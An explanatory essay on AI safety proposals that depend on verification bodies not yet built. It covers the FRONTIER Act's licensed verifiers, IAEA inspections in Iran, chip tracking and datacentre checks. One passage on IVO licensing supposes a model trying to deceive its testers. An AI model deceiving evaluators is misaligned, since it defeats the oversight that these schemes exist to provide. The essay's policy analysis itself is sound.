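# AI safety proposals that depend on verification bodies not yet built

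## What a verification body consists of, and when one counts as missing

Verification means checking whether a party keeps a rule without relying on that party's word alone. Governments have built verification bodies for nuclear material and chemical weapons, and many proposals for making advanced AI safer assume that someone will build one for AI. Some rely on inspectors who count the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models. Others rely on licensed experts who examine AI companies from the inside, or on an international agency whose staff visit datacentres. Few of these bodies exist, and most of those that do lack the powers or staff that the proposals assume. So it matters what a proposal would achieve while its verification body is missing, and how long that body would take to set up.

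The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Lori Trahan and four other members, would regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Its heaviest duty would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to judge continuously whether its safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. The duty would begin one year after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a company meets these thresholds, whichever is later. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence, so the duty would never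 begin if no competent applicant came forward.

This is sensible drafting, because companies could not obey the law otherwise. But it also means the bill's main promise depends on organisations that do not yet hold the licence, since the bill itself would create that licence. Congress had not moved quickly by the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

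### The five parts, in one inspection

A verification body needs legal authority, access, staff, methods, and consequences for any breach it finds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, has all five. A routine visit to an Iranian plant in January 2023 involved each of them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's founding Statute, which is decades old, empowers it to establish safeguards and apply them to any arrangement whose parties ask for them (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Under its safeguards agreement with the Agency, Iran must report a change in how a nuclear plant runs before making the change.

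In November 2022 Iran made a declaration of this kind about Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant. It said it would link two cascades (groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages), each of 166 machines, to produce uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors went to Fordow on 22 November and found the cascades connected as Iran had described. On 21 January 2023 they came back without notice and found the connections substantially different. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran then explained that it had made the change five days earlier, on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection that day.

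That visit depended on access. Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and lets them question the people who handle it. The state's own officials may accompany the inspectors if they do not delay them. The same article provides for a permanent staff of inspectors. At Fordow, someone had to know enough about centrifuge cascades to notice that the connections were wrong.

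The inspection also depended on methods. The inspectors compared the plant with the design questionnaire that Iran had filled in. They also took environmental samples on 22 January, in which the laboratory found particles that no inspector could have seen by walking through the building. The particles were enriched to 83.7%, close to the 90% or so needed for a bomb. Iran's government told the Agency that "unintended fluctuations" may have occurred, Dawn reported.

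On 23 January the Agency wrote to Iran that the undeclared change was inconsistent with its obligations. Two days later inspectors examined the plant again and Iran submitted a corrected questionnaire. On 1 February, eleven days after the finding, the Director General reported the matter to the Agency's Board of Governors and to the UN Security Council, and the Agency began checking more often. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2023/9)* (2023), a further report issued in March, listed both the change and the particles, along with a joint statement that the Agency and Iran had just agreed.

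The Agency could not switch off a centrifuge at any point in this chain. Under the Statute, the Board can call on a state to remedy a breach, report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials the Agency supplied. Anything stronger is up to other governments. Nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though the available technology has also limited it.

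Some definitions of verification leave out the consequences of a breach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) takes "verify" to mean being able to detect non-compliance, and leaves enforcement to later work. A report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly defines AI verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. These definitions are suitable for comparing detection techniques but too narrow for judging whether a proposal would work, because the proposals are meant to prevent dangerous training or the release of unsafe models, and detection alone does neither. The body that finds a breach need not impose the consequence itself, but someone must be able to impose it, and the finding must reach them.

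The five parts also look different when the parties are rival states. Panda separates the IAEA's checks on civil programmes inside a state from arms control, in which states check each other's compliance with a bargain. Arms control verification has sometimes been extremely intrusive, as under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It can also be entirely remote, as with the network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests, where access means getting a good signal rather than entering a site.

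### Verification, audit, evaluation and inspection

People in AI policy use "assess", "evaluate", "audit" and "verify" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups outsiders who do any of these as "third-party assessment". The activities overlap, but a proposal that needs one of them won't work well with another in its place.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of verification, in which a company states how much computing power it used to train a model and an outsider confirms the figure. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, whether or not any rule depends on the result. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release, and Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that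 developers fixed as a result.

An audit examines an organisation's records, controls and conduct against stated criteria. The FRONTIER Act includes an audit separate from the IVO's work. Every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to hire an outside auditor each year to report whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this audit with the work of the IVO, which must judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

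In an inspection, checkers visit a site, as at Fordow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules for IAEA visits to American facilities provide for routine inspections at agreed points, special inspections at additional places when the IAEA asks for them, and a further kind of access for testing whether a declaration is complete. Completeness is harder to check than accuracy, because inspectors can confirm that a declared plant matches its paperwork without learning anything about an undeclared plant elsewhere.

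The IVO does not fit neatly among these terms. Fathom, the organisation that devised the IVO model, insists that it does not audit whether a company kept its word. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom compares it to an independent crash test. Yet the FRONTIER Act defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent people may well disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its chance of contributing to mass death, though they should agree on a count of the same chips. An IVO does verify, because it can check by means that do not rest on the company's word, but the rule it checks requires judgement, whereas a nuclear inspector can often take a measurement.

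### Three ways to be missing

Some verification bodies do not exist at all, such as federally licensed IVOs and the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create, a non-profit that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

A verification body may exist without power. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, describes CAISI as such a body, since developers submit their models for testing voluntarily and can walk away at any time.

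A body may have every power it needs and still lack capacity, meaning money, people or working methods. Third Way also argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is not enough to assess model safety reliably. A lack of methods is less obvious. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit might provide, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, a problem that more inspectors or a stronger statute would not have solved.

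The distinction matters because the remedies take different amounts of time. A legislature can grant power in a single vote, recruiting takes longer, and nobody can promise a date for a method that researchers have yet to invent. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have recognised some of this. They tied the IVO duty to a licensee "with capacity", and they would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs hold licences and whether they can meet demand.

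### The removal test

A reader can find out whether a proposal presupposes a missing body by removing the checker from it and asking which of the promised effects remain.

Without IVOs, the FRONTIER Act would still require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo an annual compliance audit, whose auditors need no licence. Developers would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, under orders that lapse after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the Act would no longer provide an independent judgement of whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The Secretary would also lose a main source of warning for emergency orders, since an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic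 risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

An international limit on the size of training runs is harder to verify. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect violations, and five of them need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and infrared imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These five would still be available without inspectors. They could plausibly reveal a very large undeclared datacentre, though a determined state might bury it or disguise it as a power plant. They would reveal much less about what a declared datacentre was computing, which a verifier must know to enforce the limit. Even with inspectors on site, Wasil and colleagues expect that chips that log their own activity would probably be necessary to catch a forbidden run. The treaty therefore depends on an inspectorate and on a detection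 method that the inspectorate does not have.

The test has to account for expectations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies may invest in safeguards earlier if they anticipate independent review, so a verification body could have some effect before it starts work. That effect still depends on the body, because it lasts only as long as companies believe the body is coming, and repeated delays will weaken that belief.

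### Set-up lag and the five dates

The set-up lag is the time between the public political decision to create a verification body and its first real inspection, audit or test. Rehearsals and training visits do not count. Recording the same five dates for each body makes it easier to compare institutions as different as a treaty agency and a national testing institute: the political decision, the grant of legal authority, the first inspection (or audit or test), the first serious failure to become known, and the repair of that failure.

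Legal authority needs a separate date because a political decision does not give inspectors the right to enter a facility. The IAEA (2013) records that a conference at the United Nations approved its Statute on 23 October 1956 and that the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. The nine months between were spent on ratification, since eighteen states had to ratify it, including at least three of five named powers.

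If the FRONTIER Act became law, the first IVO report could arrive about two years later. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If they used all of that time and licensed a capable IVO the same day, the largest developers would then have a year to retain one, and the IVO would owe a report at least every six months. Any delay in licensing would add to the two years.

The last two dates are included because a first inspection is easy to achieve. A new body can visit a cooperative site where nobody expects trouble, which proves little about what happens when someone is hiding something. The failure date is when the failure became publicly known, which may be years after it began. The repair date is when the body obtained the power or method that the failure showed it lacked. Some institutions will have no fourth date, which could mean that the body is working well, is too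 young to have faced a cheat, or has missed one.

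## Compute governance: who would count the chips and check the datacentres

Most schemes for checking AI development begin with compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Developers also need data and algorithms, but those are information, and an inspector can't count them as they would chips, which are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that governments can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms. They expect this to stay true however AI methods change, because every AI system needs hardware.

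Few companies make the chips. The Dutch firm ASML builds the only machines that can print the most advanced ones, and only a handful of factories use those machines. Developers then gather tens of thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips rather than searching for the buildings, because a covert datacentre may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at splitting one training run across many sites, so the size of any single building will matter less.

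Compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. As algorithms improve, a model of a given ability takes less compute to train, so a fixed limit on compute grows looser every year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a state could verify perfectly that a training run stayed below a limit and still not know whether the limit reduced the risk.

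A compute governance scheme also needs people to do several jobs that, for the most part, nobody does yet. They would have to keep track of how many chips exist, who owns them and where they are. They would also have to visit the sites, find out what the chips computed, and act on any breach.

### The 2023 proposal and its arithmetic

Most later schemes build on a design that Yonadav Shavit set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The paper, named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, is about how a government or a rival state could confirm that nobody had broken agreed rules on large training runs.

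Under this design, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep a training transcript, a record detailed enough to show how training produced those weights. Someone would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. An inspector would then choose some chips, read their snapshots and ask for a transcript showing how each one was produced. A snapshot with no such transcript would be evidence of an undeclared training run.

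Inspectors need not read every chip. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a breach, and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a clean chip, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1% of the chips in breach and 300 sampled, this comes to about 95%.

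A verifier sampling chips at random needs more checks as the total stock grows, because a forbidden run takes a certain number of chips, and these become a smaller share of the total. If a run needs 5,000 chips, they make up 1% of a stock of 500,000, and 300 checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a stock of five million they make up only 0.1%, and the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a breach when they check a chip used in the run. If they recognise it only half the time, the 300 checks become 600.

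The verifier has to draw the sample, because the 95% figure doesn't hold if the owner picks the chips. This requires a complete list of chips and their holders, since a chip missing from the list can't be chosen, however large *n* is. The verifier could be a regulator under a national law, but under a treaty it would have to be a rival government or an agency that both sides trust.

Shavit estimated that the work would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That is a modest number for a worldwide regime. Companies have installed many more chips since 2023, so the figure would be higher today unless each inspector could cover more of them.

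### Production records and the register of owners

Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to start a list of chips. Owners could declare their chips and inspectors could confirm the count, or someone could monitor the factories and track each chip from there. The factory route would need a verifier with the right to read chipmakers' production and shipping records in several countries.

No body yet exists to count AI chips and check datacentres. The closest is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains why BIS has difficulty tracking chips. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its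 user. BIS has to trace chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips and companies' own disclosures. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

No one keeps a register of chip owners either. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends pairing remote location checks with a central chip registry. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, comes close to creating one. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and end-user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who quotes the bill at length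 but disclaims any legal expertise, wants the record made compulsory because a later treaty could use it.

That is a good argument, but a compulsory record would still have large gaps. It would omit chips that never leave the United States, and a rival state would have little reason to trust a list that Washington alone maintained. It would also start too late to record chips that had already been smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is shaky because researchers extrapolated from the schemes that investigators and journalists had caught. Even a fraction of that number would matter, because a random sample from the register could never include those chips.

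### Location checks

A register goes out of date unless someone confirms where the chips are. The leading remote method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds there and back must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of light speed, which reduces the practical limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Using servers in several places narrows the area further. The method gives a region, not an address, which Scher and Thiergart count as an advantage because owners may not want to reveal more.

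Checking where chips are would require an operator to run the servers that contact the chips, and an authority to follow up when a chip appears in the wrong country or stops replying.

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and timing-based geolocation. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and the timing method met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. They still want inspections as a follow-up, and they warn that the timing method has serious limitations. Scher and Thiergart have a hostile state in mind rather than a smuggling ring, so they think chips first need better protection against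 tampering.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later conduct fits his account, since on 30 November 2026 it said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

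Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act by early December 2026 but had not yet done so. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Leaders had not yet released the text. The same day, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

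The March version of the bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 on those terms, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030, though the department could move faster. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that the government could put in place in about a year.

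Verification under the bill also depends on which mechanism officials accept. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. If the department accepted attestations alone, the law would add paperwork without verifying what companies declared.

### Site visits

Inspectors would count the chips in a datacentre, look for tampering and install cameras to show that declared chips stay there. Governments would need inspectors and permission to enter, but Scher and Thiergart say they could start immediately because the inspections need no new technology.

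Some inspectors exist for exported goods. BIS carries out end-use checks, which the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the OIG, divides into checks on a buyer before a licence and verifications after shipment. BIS's export control officers made more than 1,400 of these checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. The amendment lists only 11 such officers abroad in 2025 and dozens of countries with no officer assigned. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12 officers. Either figure implies roughly 120 checks per officer per year, across all controlled products, including AI chips.

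The number has grown since. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that it had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. He asked for 65, as part of a plan to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said enforcement resources were "spread too thin". "Enforcement officials" may be a wider category than export control officers, though Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the 40 extra posts as being for export control officers.

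Shavit's 232 inspectors would be more than nine times the 25 officials now abroad, who also have other goods to check. That gap is large even allowing for an agency head's incentive to call staff overworked when seeking a bigger budget. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported in 2025 that the bureau had grown from 403 funded positions to 585 over about a decade but had no long-term plan for the workforce it needed. Its duties are also growing. In November 2026 the bureau added licensing checks on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and on some uses of overseas datacentres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

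The timing of visits matters as well as the number. The March version of the Chip Security Act permits "periodic" on-site audits as one mechanism. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, and the unannounced visit to Fordow supports this. None of these officers has authority to inspect a Chinese government datacentre or an American one under a treaty. Several draft treaties would create inspectors with that authority.

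### What the chips computed

Even a full count of the chips would not show what they are computing. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining problem into four questions. Did the declared models and outputs come from the computation the owner described? Do those models, data and code have the properties the rule requires? Do the declared uses account for everything a known datacentre did? Has anyone hidden a datacentre, or a large scattered stock of chips?

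Compute accounting addresses the third question. The owner records every job, and the verifier checks that the jobs add up to what the chips could have done. For example, a site with 10,000 chips running for 30 days supplies 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs three million chip-hours could not fit in those hours. But twenty such sites would leave a total of 7.2 million unexplained, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country, which again requires the complete register.

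To test the records themselves, a verifier could rerun a random part of the declared work and compare the results, but this would require the developer's code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Both sides would have to trust the computers that do the rerunning, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Their preferred shortcut is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups.

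Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into the chips, which would log their activity
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use, to test whether the declared work adds up
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
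- national intelligence

The argument for using six layers is that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully. The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. They list eleven unsolved technical problems, from vetting chip designs to building tamper-proof enclosures, but their summary doesn't estimate when that progress will come.

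Harack and colleagues deliberately make the task of verification hard. They assume that developers can split training across many sites at little cost, that algorithms may improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. On these assumptions, they judge that nobody could verify rules on datacentre computation today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. That effort would have to produce special-purpose verification hardware inside datacentres and a jointly verified datacentre that could examine sensitive material without leaking it. They are more optimistic about agreements to pool resources, which they consider verifiable now, and much less optimistic about rules for AI-enabled weapons.

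| Method | Estimate of readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little preparation; effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology, plus access | Scher and Thiergart |
| A secure monitoring processor fitted beside existing chips | One version designed and tested in under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
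| Rules on datacentre computation between states | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| International detection of computing emergencies | "Maybe" after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Security features built into chips | No date; unsolved technical problems | Baker and colleagues |

These are the judgements of specialists, who drew on the literature and on conversations with other experts. They are not measurements, and they are less independent than three separate reports would suggest: Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage is an author of both that report and the RAND paper. The estimates also count from the start of serious work. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that a monitoring processor could be ready in under two years. In March 2026 MIRI's *Summary* of their paper still described it as a proposed design.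 (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked on the survey, believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and wants governments to be ready to verify a halt.)

The reports differ in tone mainly over access. Scher and Thiergart call verification of many agreements likely feasible even at short notice, but concede that most of their methods need years of research. Both can be true if states admit inspectors, who can often do the job of the missing technology. States that refuse inspectors on grounds of secrecy would have to wait for devices that reveal only whether they are complying. A newer design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, is meant to shorten that wait by capturing evidence with network taps and analysing random samples on isolated machines. The owner commits to its records before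 it knows which ones the verifier will choose.

### What happens after a finding

BIS can itself punish breaches of export controls. Kessler told the committee that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that its agents had helped obtain an indictment over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. A treaty between great powers would have no such enforcer unless its members created one, and they would probably rely instead, as the IAEA does, on reporting breaches to other governments.

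A chip could also enforce a rule directly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks on a chip would each check for current authorisation and halt essential operations without it. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of a chip's tens of billions of transistors. The design is for future chips, and it leaves open the hardest question, which is who would issue the authorisation. No government would want a rival to be able to switch off its datacentres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

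In the near term, the existing bureau, BIS, will have to respond to failed location checks. The March version of the Chip Security Act would require companies to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Feldgoise and his colleagues see such leads as a main benefit of location checks. Kessler testified that his enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle.

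## Bills that would license private verifiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security is short of staff, and a new government inspectorate for AI would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as AI companies do. Several American proposals would have private organisations do the checking instead. The most developed would have the government license these organisations and require the largest companies to hire one.

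Earlier plans would have licensed the AI companies themselves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale, with the power to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework built around a similar body. Congress did not create such an agency, which would have needed enough experts to judge every advanced model itself.

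Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had already proposed a smaller role for government. They described it in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets*, an April 2023 paper. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it, and each company must buy services from one of these regulators. A government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and let the private regulators work out how carmakers should meet it. It would then monitor the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed.

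The IVO applies much the same idea to catastrophic risk from AI. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify developers in return for some legal protection. The FRONTIER Act is the main federal version. Its sponsors drew it from a broader package called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Fathom (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification, though Fathom designed the model and is not a neutral judge of it.

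### Three tiers and a new office

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. It counts revenue and spending as totals over the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside check | Start of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None; the developer publishes a report on each model and reports serious incidents | – |
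| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Annual compliance audit by a firm that needs no licence | One year after the Act becomes law |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed IVO, as well as the audit | One year after the first capable IVO gets a licence |

Officials could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill tells them to take account of improvements in algorithms, which let developers train a model of a given ability with less compute each year. A model as dangerous as today's best could eventually be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the Act, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

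A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would do most of the work. The bill does not mention Senate confirmation, which might save some months. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, on the content of safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. Each set would have to go through public notice and comment. By the same deadline, the office would have to open two confidential channels for reports from developers. The 180 days would start when the Act became law, even if no one had yet taken the job.

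The bill provides no money for licensing. Large developers would pay a fee, but it would cover only the cost of keeping a register of their names and owners. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department found funds elsewhere, there might be no official to license the verifiers.

### What an IVO would need to get a licence, and keep it

An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe fixes and check that companies made them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could form panels of experts on particular risks to advise on each licence. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed achieved acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

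Read literally, this test is very demanding. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the two highest levels of audit assurance were not yet feasible, and an honest applicant would struggle to show that its methods "ensure" anything about a model that may be trying to deceive its testers. The bill leaves the strictness of the test to the rules. A strict Under Secretary might license nobody for years, while a lenient one might accept the best methods available, so that licences would come sooner but give less assurance.

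The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO strayed materially from its plan, lost its independence or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the company then failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

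If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some such protection, probably no small organisation would enter the business, since a single incident could bankrupt it. But the fear of a ruinous lawsuit, which usually deters professionals from carelessness, would be almost absent.

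### The compliance audit and the IVO assessment

Besides asking different questions, the compliance audit and the IVO assessment would work under different rules on access and reporting.

The audit firm would need only "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It could have no financial stake in the developer, and its fee could not depend on its findings. It would have a right of access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, but the developer could make auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and forbid them to copy material. The developer would receive the finished report and have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the government.

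The IVO would be better placed. A developer could impose only security measures "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would also cover models that the developer used only internally. If the IVO later concluded that a clean report no longer held, it would have seven days to tell both. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

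After each report the developer would have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. The opinion would go to the Under Secretary. A company that failed to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. No penalty in the text applies to a company that answers the report but makes an inadequate fix. Only an imminent danger would trigger the 72-hour referral to the Secretary of Commerce. A company whose poor safeguards posed no imminent danger would face some bad publicity and perhaps whatever consequences the licensing rules added.

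The Secretary's emergency powers are much stronger. A provisional order could halt a model's development, release or internal use before the Secretary completed a formal finding, and until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That provision responds to the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's model Fable earlier in 2026. LawAI, a legal research group, describes those controls as amounting in practice to an order to withdraw the model from the public, and concluded that the episode made a proper statutory framework urgent.

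### The dormancy clause

The emergency powers would exist from the day the Act became law. The IVO duty would not, because section 5(b) ties it to the date on which the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. The longest path to a first report has four steps:

- 180 days for the licensing rules
- an unlimited period, *L*, for the first capable IVO to apply and get its licence
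- one year for the largest developers to retain an IVO
- up to six months for the IVO's first report

These add up to about two years plus *L*. The table shows the latest dates if the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027. The last column uses nine months only as an illustration of how long officials might take to invite applications, read the plans, consult panels and make their findings.

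| Step | Licence on the day the rules appear | Licence nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing rules | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| First capable IVO licensed | 30 June 2027 | 30 March 2028 |
| Largest developers retain an IVO | 30 June 2028 | 30 March 2029 |
| First report | End of December 2028 | End of September 2029 |

Officials could finish the rules early, and a company could hire an IVO as soon as one had a licence. But only *L* has no upper limit, because the bill does not require anyone to apply for a licence, sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to decide on an application, and provides for no other body to step in if no application succeeds. Delay would benefit a company that wanted to avoid verification, as well as an administration that disliked the law but did not want to repeal it.

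The clause does solve a problem. With a fixed date, companies might have to break the law because no one could lawfully assess them, or officials might rush to license weak applicants to prevent that. Section 5(b) lets the Under Secretary refuse a bad applicant without putting companies in that position.

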